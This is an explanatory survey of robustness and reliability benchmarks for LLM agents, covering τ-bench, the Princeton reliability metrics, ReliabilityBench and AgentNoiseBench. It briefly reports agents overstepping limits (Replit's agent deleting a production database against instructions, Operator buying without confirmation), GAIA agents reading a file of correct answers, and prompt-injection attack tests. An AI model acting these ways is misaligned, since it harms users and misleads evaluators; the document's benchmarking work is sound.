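# Robustness benchmarks and diagnostic protocols for LLM agents: what they measure and where they disagree

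## What an agent robustness test is

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task in steps, calling software tools and using what they return to choose its next step. Companies use agents for customer service, programming, web research and office work. A robustness test measures how much of its performance an agent keeps when conditions get worse, such as when a customer words a request badly, a database times out, or a web page contains instructions planted by an attacker. Researchers have built robustness tests for agents since 2024 and published most of them in 2026.

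### One refund, step by step

One task in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), set in a simulated online shop, has all the usual parts. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The correct outcome is to return the bottle for a refund of $54.04, because the exchange would save her only $41.64.

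The model is only one component of this test. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. The tools are 15 functions, most of which read or change the shop's records. The policy is a written document in the model's prompt. A second language model plays Mei, following instructions that the agent cannot read. A grading script runs at the end.

Mei opens with her request. The scaffold gives the model the policy, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and the model produces either a message to Mei or a tool call. The scaffold executes any tool call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. In a good run, the agent looks up Mei by name and postcode, fetches her order and the prices of the alternatives, works out both savings, tells her the amounts, gets her confirmation, and calls the return function with the right order,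 item and payment card. When the conversation ends, the grader checks only that the shop's database matches the one correct end state and that the agent's messages contain both amounts, so an agent that breaks the policy by skipping the confirmation still passes. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a more general loop that also retrieves stored memories before each action and validates the action before executing it.

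Something can go wrong at nearly every point in this loop.

| Where | In the refund task | Example of a disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's request | Mei's opening message | She leaves out a detail, or adds an irrelevant story |
| Policy | The rule on returns and exchanges | The agent gets an outdated version |
| Carried-over context | A summary of an earlier chat | The summary contains the wrong order number |
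| Tool descriptions | Name and arguments of the return function | The description no longer matches the function |
| Tool results | Order record, prices | A timeout, or a tidy record with a false price |
| Text from third parties | A product review that the agent reads | An attacker's instruction to refund a different card |

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the first four of these places, and treats the fields that a tool returns as part of the tool's description. In its example, the outdated policy can lead the agent to approve a refund that current rules prohibit, and nobody can undo the transaction.

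Even a run with no deliberate disturbances can contain accidental ones, because the language model playing the customer makes mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, reports a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in the retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. The rates fell to 16% and 6% in a new set of tasks where the customer operates a simulated phone through a fixed set of tools, which leaves it less room to improvise. People have also found errors in τ-bench's answer key.

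### Clean run, perturbed run

A basic agent robustness test runs each task in an existing benchmark (the host benchmark) twice. The first run adds nothing to the task and is called the clean run. The second makes one deliberate change, called the perturbation, to the request, context, tools or environment. The test grades both runs the same way and compares the results. If the model, scaffold and grader stay fixed, any difference comes from the perturbation or from chance.

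The main difficulty is changing the task fairly. Xu and colleagues have a separate language model check every altered task and reject it unless exactly one place has changed, the goal is the same, and at least one route to a correct result remains. Without this last property, called solvability, the test penalises agents for failing tasks that no agent could complete. Deleting information is harder to do fairly because the task may need the deleted fact, so they have the simulated user supply it only if the agent asks.

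Robustness tests commonly express the damage as an absolute or a relative loss. Absolute loss is the clean score minus the perturbed score, in percentage points. Relative loss is that difference divided by the clean score. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% loses 20 points, or 25% of its clean score. One that falls from 30% to 15% loses 15 points, or 50% of its clean score. The second agent is more robust by absolute loss but less robust by relative loss.

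Chance alone can produce pairs in which the clean run succeeds and the perturbed run fails. Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time and a perturbation has no effect. The two runs will still differ in this way in 16% of pairs. Over many tasks, these pairs cancel against the ones that go the other way, so the average loss comes out about right. But anyone who looks for causes in the "clean success, perturbed failure" pairs will be trying to explain some failures that happened by chance.

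### The host benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur as hosts or points of comparison.

- τ-bench, the source of Mei's refund, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.
- τ²-bench keeps those two domains and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too. The agent may have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone, Barres and colleagues explain.
- VitaBench, which the Meituan LongCat Team (2025) built at a Chinese delivery company, has 400 tasks in delivery, in-store purchases and travel, with 66 tools. It has no policy document (the rules are implicit in how the tools depend on each other), and a language model grades each run against a list of criteria.
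- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), consists of 466 questions at three levels of difficulty, most of which take web browsing, files or other tools to answer. Each has one short correct answer, so a program can grade by near-exact match.
- Toolathlon, from *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) by Li, Zhao and colleagues, has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. A task takes about 20 turns on average, and a script written for that task checks the result.
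- APEX-Agents, by Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), has 480 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote from their own kind of work. A language model judges the output against the experts' criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

A score on any of these depends on both the model and the scaffold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports GAIA results with 14 models and two scaffolds. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% in one scaffold at its low reasoning setting and 55.8% in the other at its high setting, so more reasoning did not make up for the change of scaffold. A robustness test that swapped scaffolds between the clean and perturbed runs could not separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of the swap.

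### Success once, success every time

The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. It hides how the successes are distributed, and two other measures bring some of that back. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits work like programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs succeed, for work like customer service, where every customer gets one attempt. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

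pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, pass^2 is 15/28, about 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, about 96%. At k = 1, both equal the success rate.

The success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and is equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, about 43%. For any given success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent's chance of success is the same on every task. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half, its success rate is still 90%, but pass^8 is about 58%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, pass^8 is 90%. So a large gap between the success rate and pass^k means that the agent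 succeeds only some of the time on many tasks, while a small gap is compatible with an agent that fails the same tasks every time.

The 2024 results from τ-bench made this gap well known. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded on about 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. Its pass^8 on retail, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. This is usually, and fairly, cited as a sign of how erratic agents were. But if every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the agent must have been reliable on a sizeable group of tasks and unreliable on the rest.

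Those runs used the same database and customer instructions. The researchers made the agent's sampling as deterministic as possible but left the simulated customer's sampling random, so much of the variation presumably began with the customer's phrasing. That makes pass^8 on τ-bench a mild robustness test. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, classes it as a test of consistency only, because τ-bench contains no deliberate perturbations or faults. The two descriptions are compatible as long as a low pass^8 isn't attributed purely to randomness inside the model.

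The gap seen in 2024 models persists in newer ones. On *E-Bench* (July 2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, the leading model, Kimi-K3, had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. GPT-5.5 had 83.0% and 57.6%. On the harder APEX-Agents tasks, Vidgen and colleagues measured a success rate of 24.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, with a pass@8 of 36.7% and a pass^8 of 13.4%. These runs included no perturbations, so a robustness test has to distinguish the effect of a perturbation from this much variation between runs.

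### Earlier tests, for single answers

Robustness tests for language models predate agents, and the early ones scored one answer at a time. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the instructions for eight kinds of task, including sentiment analysis, translation and maths. They introduced typos, swapped words for near-synonyms, appended irrelevant sentences, and used phrasings translated from other languages, producing 4,788 altered prompts. The two word-swapping methods lowered performance the most, by an average of 31% and 33%. GPT-4's performance dropped 8% on average, against 69% for the small open model Vicuna. But the researchers had tuned GPT-4's prompts against ChatGPT, because tuning them against GPT-4 cost too much, so GPT-4's test was easier.

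*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tests robustness without an attacker. It tests models on the same questions with ten ordinary wordings, with the answer options in different orders, and with five random seeds. It reports the range of accuracy and a consistency rate, which is the share of all pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If eight of ten wordings produce the same answer and the other two produce two different ones, 28 of the 45 pairs agree, or 62%. Reordering the options turned a near-tie between two Llama models (70.5% against 69.5%) into a 12-point gap. High consistency does not imply high accuracy, since the smallest model in the study had low accuracy but was the most consistent across seeds on both multiple-choice datasets.

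Math-RoB, by Yu, Jing and colleagues (2025), changes the problem itself. One variant tells the model to read every minus sign as a plus, another replaces numbers with Greek letters, and another deletes a number that the problem needs. With Greek letters, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 82.5%, but the set has only 40 questions, so the drop amounts to six questions. Tests of this kind are still useful for newer models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), the leading commercial models held up better, but all five open-weight models lost accuracy.

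These protocols are limited as tests of agents because the model gets one input and produces one output, and nothing it does changes its next input. In Mei's case, if a lookup returns a false price, the agent computes a false saving and reports it. Mei relies on that figure and picks the exchange. The agent carries it out, and the policy now bars the return she should have had. A single-answer test would count only the wrong number, not what followed from it. Yao and colleagues saw failures of this kind, in which simulated customers cancelled or exchanged items because the agent had given them a wrong price.

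Small effects also compound over many steps. Suppose a perturbation lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 98%. A single-answer test would show a one-point drop, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Over 20 independent steps, success falls from 82% to 67%. Real steps aren't independent, so this estimate can be off in either direction. One mistake may cause the next, or the agent may catch it, query the database again and recover. Single-answer tests also miss these recoveries. When Math-RoB deletes a number from a problem, the model can guess or point out the gap, whereas an agent can ask the customer for the missing information.

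### Five approaches

Researchers have extended the clean-versus-perturbed design in several ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) treats robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. Noise benchmarks such as AgentNoiseBench and AgentPerturb imitate the ordinary imperfections of users, documents and tools. Recovery tests such as ToolMaze make tools fail mid-task and measure whether the agent finds another way to finish. Attack tests such as AgentDojo plant an adversary's instructions in material that the agent reads while working. Some researchers also use perturbations in training. The method in *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) mixes perturbed runs into an agent's training and adds more noise once the gap between clean and noisy success becomes small.

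## Robustness as one part of reliability

Robustness is only one of the things an operator needs to know about an agent. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton draw this point from industries where failures kill people. Aviation regulators require more than good average performance. They require flight software to behave deterministically, test sensors in extreme temperatures and vibration, and aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is. The researchers identified four properties that such industries have in common. Consistency means doing the same thing under the same conditions, and robustness means losing performance gradually when conditions get worse. Predictability means knowing when failure is likely, and safety means limiting the harm when it happens.

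The success rate does not measure any of this. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of refunds correctly in Mei's shop. The first fails on every order paid for with a gift card, and the second fails on a random fifth of orders. The shop can send gift-card orders to a human and use the first agent for everything else, but it has no comparable fix for the second agent, whose failures are random.

The group also point to real incidents. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite an instruction not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. The group conclude that their metrics could have exposed each weakness before release, but they matched metrics to incidents in hindsight and did not test the three systems.

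Reliability engineers use the word "reliability" more strictly, for the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Calculating it requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands on the system, and a fixed set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think the field hasn't settled any of these for agents, but that researchers should start measuring anyway. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adopt the four properties and add two: recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether they can audit and constrain the agent over time). But they accept a reliability claim only with a definition of failure, a specified range of conditions and documented evidence, and they want affected parts retested whenever a prompt, model or tool changes.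 I don't see much conflict between the two positions in practice, because a shop that deploys one agent can write down its policy, its tools and what counts as a bad refund, while researchers comparing 15 models on general tasks can't.

### Scoring consistency

The Princeton framework has twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. Four of them measure consistency. For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task K times and compute p̂, the share of runs that succeed. Then:

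C_out = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

This score is based on the variance of pass/fail results, p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The variance peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)². With five runs, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04, while five successes and zero successes both score 1.

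An agent that fails a task on every run scores well on consistency because the metric measures only whether the runs agree. The group chose this deliberately, since accuracy already counts the failures, and an operator can identify a task that always fails and give it to someone else. They publish current results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the scores can still look strange. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest of the 15 agents gets 12.9% of answers right but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as agents that get 73.3% and 79.2% right.

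The group describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but C_out isn't entirely independent of it. Like pass^k, C_out is lowest for a given accuracy when every task has the same success rate. That minimum is (2 × 0.129 − 1)² = 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy, 0 at 50% and 0.34 at 79.2%. So an agent that nearly always fails can't get a very low consistency score, however erratic it is. Using five runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2.

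An earlier version of the formula had the opposite fault. It overstated the variance by a factor of K/(K − 1), so any task without unanimous outcomes scored 0, even with four successes in five. Readers of the preprint spotted the mistake and the group corrected it. *New Paper*, the blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announcing the preprint, reports outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. People still quote figures like these, but they come from the old formula and aren't comparable with current scores.

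Two more metrics compare the steps an agent takes. One compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. The other compares the order of the actions, by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose an agent finds the customer, fetches the order, checks prices and issues the refund, then swaps the middle two steps in the next run. The first metric is 1 because the actions are the same, and the second is 0.5 because two of the four steps need replacing. The fourth consistency metric, for resources, falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more from run to run. If their standard deviations average 25% of their means, the score is e^−0.25, or 0.78.

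More consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score perfectly on consistency and be useless, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The most robust policy can also be an inconsistent one. According to the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an agent that optimises for the worst case can benefit from choosing at random. If one of two suppliers is going to fail and you have to plan for the worst, always ordering from the same one guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin guarantees a 50% chance of delivery.

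### Scoring robustness, predictability and safety

The three robustness metrics are ratios of accuracy under a perturbation to accuracy in clean runs, capped at 1:

R_fault = min(accuracy with tool faults / clean accuracy, 1)

R_env = min(accuracy with changed data and tool formats / clean accuracy, 1)

R_prompt = min(accuracy with reworded requests / clean accuracy, 1)

Each one is 1 minus the relative loss, so an agent that loses a quarter of its clean score gets 0.75. The cap discards any improvement under the perturbation, even by chance, but chance losses still count. A harmless perturbation would therefore score a little below 1 on average.

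To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures how closely these ratings match actual success rates. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score, which reflects both, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence (rescaled to between 0 and 1) and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

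An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check, and its Brier score is 0.79. A second agent, also right 70% of the time, reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration score is worse, at 0.875, but its Brier score is better, at 0.97. The group use only the Brier score for the predictability total. This makes the total depend on accuracy again, because an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

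For safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for violations of set rules, such as charging a wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. The harm score covers only the tasks with violations and is 1 minus their average severity, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The two combine as:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

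Safety is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Compliance is 1 minus that probability, and the harm score is 1 minus that severity. On τ-bench, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a compliance of 0.359 and a harm score of 0.300 for that small model from early 2024, so its safety score is 1 − 0.641 × 0.7 = 0.55. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists 0.949 and 0.375, for a safety score of 1 − 0.051 × 0.625 = 0.97. GPT-5.2 scored higher mainly because it broke rules far less often, since its violations were nearly as severe on average as the older model's.

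The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare and would barely change an average. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Its safety score would be 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the total, the catastrophes would lower the total by 0.0025. They therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. I think this only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as the agent that causes a catastrophe in 1%.

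A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, raised other objections to the overall score: equal weights suit no particular use, models rate their own confidence poorly, and nobody has established how reliable the GPT-4o judge is. The reviewer also suspected double counting if, for example, consistent agents tend to be well calibrated. Claude 3 Haiku's results on τ-bench are a good argument against using the total at all. The model succeeded in 20.5% of runs and broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, yet its overall reliability is 0.70, against 0.81 for GPT-5.2. An operator who saw only those two totals would badly misjudge Claude 3 Haiku. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before testing starts, which seems better than combining them.

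### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each benchmark had its own scaffold, which all models used.

The protocol had these parts:

- Five clean runs per task, with the model's sampling randomness turned off where the provider allowed it. The group note that this may overestimate the reliability of agents in normal use.
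- Five rewordings of each request, written by GPT-4o in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Changed formats, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00" or a field called flightNumber in place of flight_number.
- Tool faults with a probability of 0.2 per call. Nine in ten were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

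The fault test leaves agents few faults to handle. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Since faults are injected into 20% of calls, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) return a fault that the agent has to deal with. Under this protocol, most models scored close to 1 for faults and changed formats, and scores varied more for rewording.

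Outcome consistency was modest even for the newest models. The group also found that agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order, a pattern they call "what but not when". Averaged over both benchmarks, the tracker's scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Some of this gap results from how the metrics are defined, because any difference in the mix of actions also makes the sequences differ, but runs with the same mix can still differ in order. Costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, where an agent may need a few web pages on one run and dozens on the next.

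On predictability, the newer models were better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude models were best. The newer models improved less at telling their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, letting an agent decline the tasks it was least sure of would have raised most models' accuracy no more than declining tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better, but with 26 tasks, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has only about five tasks' worth of failures to identify, so I wouldn't rank the models on this. On GAIA, most models had some ability to pick out their failures, but the newer ones weren't reliably better at it.

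The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. The errors in τ-bench's answer key had distorted these results too. When the researchers dropped the 24 faulty tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong.

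The current tracker lists the same 15 models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it covers nothing released after May 2026. The most reliable agent has an overall reliability of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks third in reliability with 0.85, and the least accurate, at 16.7%, has 0.69. A model's scores can also differ between the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

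For the final version, the Princeton team also repaired the GAIA scaffold. Agents could read a file that contained the correct answers, and some went directly to websites that host them. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A bug like that lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because a task that fails every time gets a consistency score of 1.

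### ReliabilityBench: disturbances in combination

The Princeton tests apply one kind of perturbation at a time, so they can't show whether two kinds do more damage together. If rewording alone leaves 90% of an agent's clean success, and faults alone leave 90%, independent effects would leave 81% when both occur. A result of 60% would mean that each makes the other worse. *ReliabilityBench* is built to detect this. Its central quantity is the reliability surface:

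R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with requests reworded at level ε and tool faults at level λ

At ε = 0.1, the request contains synonyms, different date formats or reordered conditions. At ε = 0.2, it may also contain irrelevant details, a correction partway through, or a full paraphrase. At λ = 0.2, 15% to 20% of tool calls run into timeouts, rate limits, partial or outdated data, or changed formats.

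Gupta grades only the end state, much as τ-bench does. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. If the two available flights cost $500 and $300, for example, the grader checks that Bob has a confirmed booking on the $300 flight. The reworded tasks borrow from metamorphic testing, a software-testing method that checks whether related inputs produce results that are related in the expected way. Here, two wordings of the same request should lead to the same bookings.

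The main experiment used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each ran every task twice in every combination of two scaffolds, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, for a total of 480 runs per model. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with rewording at ε = 0.2. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.75%, and it cost 82 times as much to run.

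The two scaffolds were ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures. With Gemini, ReAct succeeded in 97.5% of runs on the original wording and 90.0% at ε = 0.2, compared with 96.3% and 86.3% for Reflexion. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults (81%), and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust and that self-reflection may amplify the effect of faults.

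Gemini's fall in success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% could have happened because the rewording made just two of the 20 tasks impossible. Each rate pools 160 runs, with eight runs per task and two per setting, so the fall is from 155 successes to 141. If the runs were independent, the difference would be about three standard errors, which is convincing, but runs of the same task may succeed or fail together. Making two tasks impossible could remove up to 16 successes, more than the 14 lost, even if the other 18 tasks were unaffected. Gupta describes no check that reworded tasks remain solvable. GPT-4o's similar fall doesn't settle the matter, because it was tested on the same 20 tasks.

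A better analysis would compare results task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with two tests. McNemar's test counts the tasks that go from being solved every time to failing at least once, or the reverse, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task. Both need results for individual tasks, but Gupta reports only aggregate rates. As a rough guide, if no task improved, at least six of the 20 would have to get worse for a simple sign test to reach the usual 5% threshold.

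The comparison of scaffolds is even weaker. At ε = 0.2, ReAct leads by 72 successes to 69, out of 80 runs each. With the original wording, it leads by 78 to 77. The gap in recovery looks larger, but it is only about 1.6 standard errors even if every fault is treated as independent, and faults in the same run are not independent. A separate test of fault types also found only small differences. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits only, 77 with mixed faults, 78 with partial responses and 79 with timeouts. Gupta names rate limits as the most damaging fault based on a difference of two runs from the mixed condition.

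Some of the published figures don't fit the design. Gupta reports a pass^2 of 84.0% for Gemini under combined rewording and faults, but that setting has 40 pairs of runs, and no whole number of pairs out of 40 gives 84.0%. The only number that could show whether the two disturbances compound is therefore unusable. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, a much larger drop than the rewording experiment found. The design is still useful, and there is moderate evidence that rewording lowered the success rates of these two older models. The surface would be worth measuring again with a few hundred tasks.

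### Would enough capability make this redundant?

One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable agent needs no separate reliability metrics, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. On this view, developers should work on accuracy, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds at 100% accuracy but reply that it has little practical force below that. Current models are well short of perfect on realistic agent tasks, and researchers keep making the tasks harder. Meanwhile, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two in Mei's shop. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues consider a stronger version of the objection, that perhaps people could live with unpredictable failures if they happened only 1% of the time. They disagree for high-stakes,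 unsupervised work, where they think accuracy must reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there, though they say they could be wrong.

The formulas show where the objection applies. The lowest possible outcome consistency is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%. So the metric can still separate very different agents at 80%, which is about where the best agents on the tracker are, but it adds almost nothing at 99%. The Brier score behaves similarly, since even an agent that always reports full confidence scores 0.99 at 99% accuracy. For consistency and predictability, then, the objection becomes correct well before perfect accuracy, except where a 1% failure rate is itself too high.

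High accuracy on clean tasks doesn't guarantee robustness. The robustness ratios compare clean accuracy with accuracy under other conditions, and the first doesn't mathematically determine the second. An agent could succeed in 99% of clean runs and in half of those where the customer writes carelessly. Such an agent is perhaps not really capable, but nobody would find that out without running the perturbed tasks.

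## Robustness as performance under realistic noise

Noise benchmarks run those perturbed tasks, using ordinary imperfections that leave each task solvable.

Testing under realistic noise is useful partly because an agent in a busy shop will meet vague requests and incomplete records every day, and attackers much less often. Failures are also easier to interpret when the noise is realistic and the task is still solvable, because they then count against the agent. Almost any agent fails if its instructions are scrambled badly enough, so a failure of that kind doesn't help predict how it will handle real customers. However, a benchmark that discards impossible tasks can't reward an agent for stopping and explaining why when noise makes a task impossible, as a good agent should.

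Some evidence suggests that real users are harder to serve than the polite, precise ones in most benchmarks. Yu et al. (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, based their tasks on patterns in real user behaviour, and none of 57 models got more than 15% right. They attribute this to the users' behaviour rather than to complicated tasks. Shim et al. (2026), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, made simulated customers uncooperative but had them still supply everything the agent needed. Leading agents did significantly worse on τ-bench with these customers. Ao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *ResiliBench*, make tools fail with set probabilities and vary the quality of the workflow instructions given to the agent.

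### Noise from real conversations

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts common and damaging imperfections from logs of real conversations between users and agents into five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise. Its examples all start from one task, in which an airline customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The clean record shows an economy ticket with one bag.

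| Noise | In the suitcase task |
| --- | --- |
| User: ambiguous | The customer no longer mentions the reservation |
| User: inconsistent | The customer thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User: redundant | The customer asks the same thing twice |
| User: topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User: boundary probing | The customer asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable |
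| Tool: execution failure | The reservation system returns a "service unavailable" error |
| Tool: incomplete | The record lacks the cabin class |
| Tool: erroneous | The record shows a first-class ticket with three bags |
| Tool: misleading | A note claims that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool: redundant | The record includes timestamps and log numbers |

Most of these leave an obvious route to the right answer, but the erroneous record is well formed, and nothing in it shows that the customer really has an economy ticket. The agent can only find the error by looking beyond that record. Wang and colleagues don't say whether a second lookup would return the true record. If it returned the same false one, and no other source had the correct information, the task would be unsolvable.

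### A search for the most harmful noise

The categories come from logs, but the noise itself comes from a language model that follows a prompt. The researchers search for the prompt that does the most damage:

θ* = arg max over θ of L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to I_solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

- x is what the agent would normally receive at some step, either a user's message or a tool's result.
- G is the model that writes the noise. Its weights stay fixed.
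- θ is G's system prompt, the only thing that the search changes. G(x; θ) is the noisy version of x.
- A_ref is the reference agent, a strong model on which the researchers try out the noise. They give OpenAI's o3 as an example.
- L_deg is the amount by which the noise lowers the reference agent's performance.
- I_solvable is 1 if a correct route to completion remains, and 0 if not.
- θ* is the most harmful prompt that meets this condition.

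The researchers revise θ repeatedly, then freeze the selected version and use it to generate noise for every model. All models therefore face the same noise generator, G, with the same instructions. The noise can still differ between models because G rewrites whatever each agent receives.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they check that tasks are solvable. This check matters more here than in a benchmark without a search, because unsolvable tasks lower agents' performance the most, so the search will tend to find any that the check misses.

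They also define a strict form of success, which requires every step to be valid:

Success = (I₁ × I₂ × … × I_T) × I_task

I_task is 1 if the final outcome is correct. Each of the other terms is 1 if its step is consistent with the task's requirements and shows no deviation caused by the noise. One invalid step makes the whole product 0. This rules out lucky successes, such as reaching the right booking through a wrong calculation. It also fails an agent that recovers from an error, which many operators would call robust. For example, the agent might believe the false record, tell the customer that three bags are fine, then check again and correct itself.

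It is unclear whether the main results use this rule or the host benchmarks' own grading. If the rule applied only to noisy runs, the measured loss would include the effects of both noise and stricter grading.

### What the models lost

The researchers added noise to a quarter of the tasks in τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and to 500 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two search datasets whose questions require combining several facts. These questions involve no conversation with a user, so they received only tool noise. The researchers tested 24 models by their count, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran some of them both with and without a reasoning mode. Each model attempted each task four times.

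Wang and colleagues report an average performance loss of 20.8% under noise, with losses of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-Bench and 16.8% on the search questions. These are relative losses, or close to it. On τ²-Bench, the average score falls from about 64% to 49%, and tool noise lowers it more than user noise does. Recalculating from the main table, with the two kinds of noise weighted equally, gives losses of about 23% for τ²-Bench, 21% for VitaBench and 20% for search. This supports the overall figure, but the largest loss is now on τ²-Bench rather than VitaBench.

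The 20.8% drop comes from runs that all contain noise, which the search made as harmful as it could. It therefore doesn't forecast how a deployed agent would perform, even though the noise categories are realistic. If a tenth of a company's conversations contained noise this harmful, its overall success rate would fall by about 2%. The benchmark doesn't use the real proportion of noisy conversations, which could have been taken from the logs.

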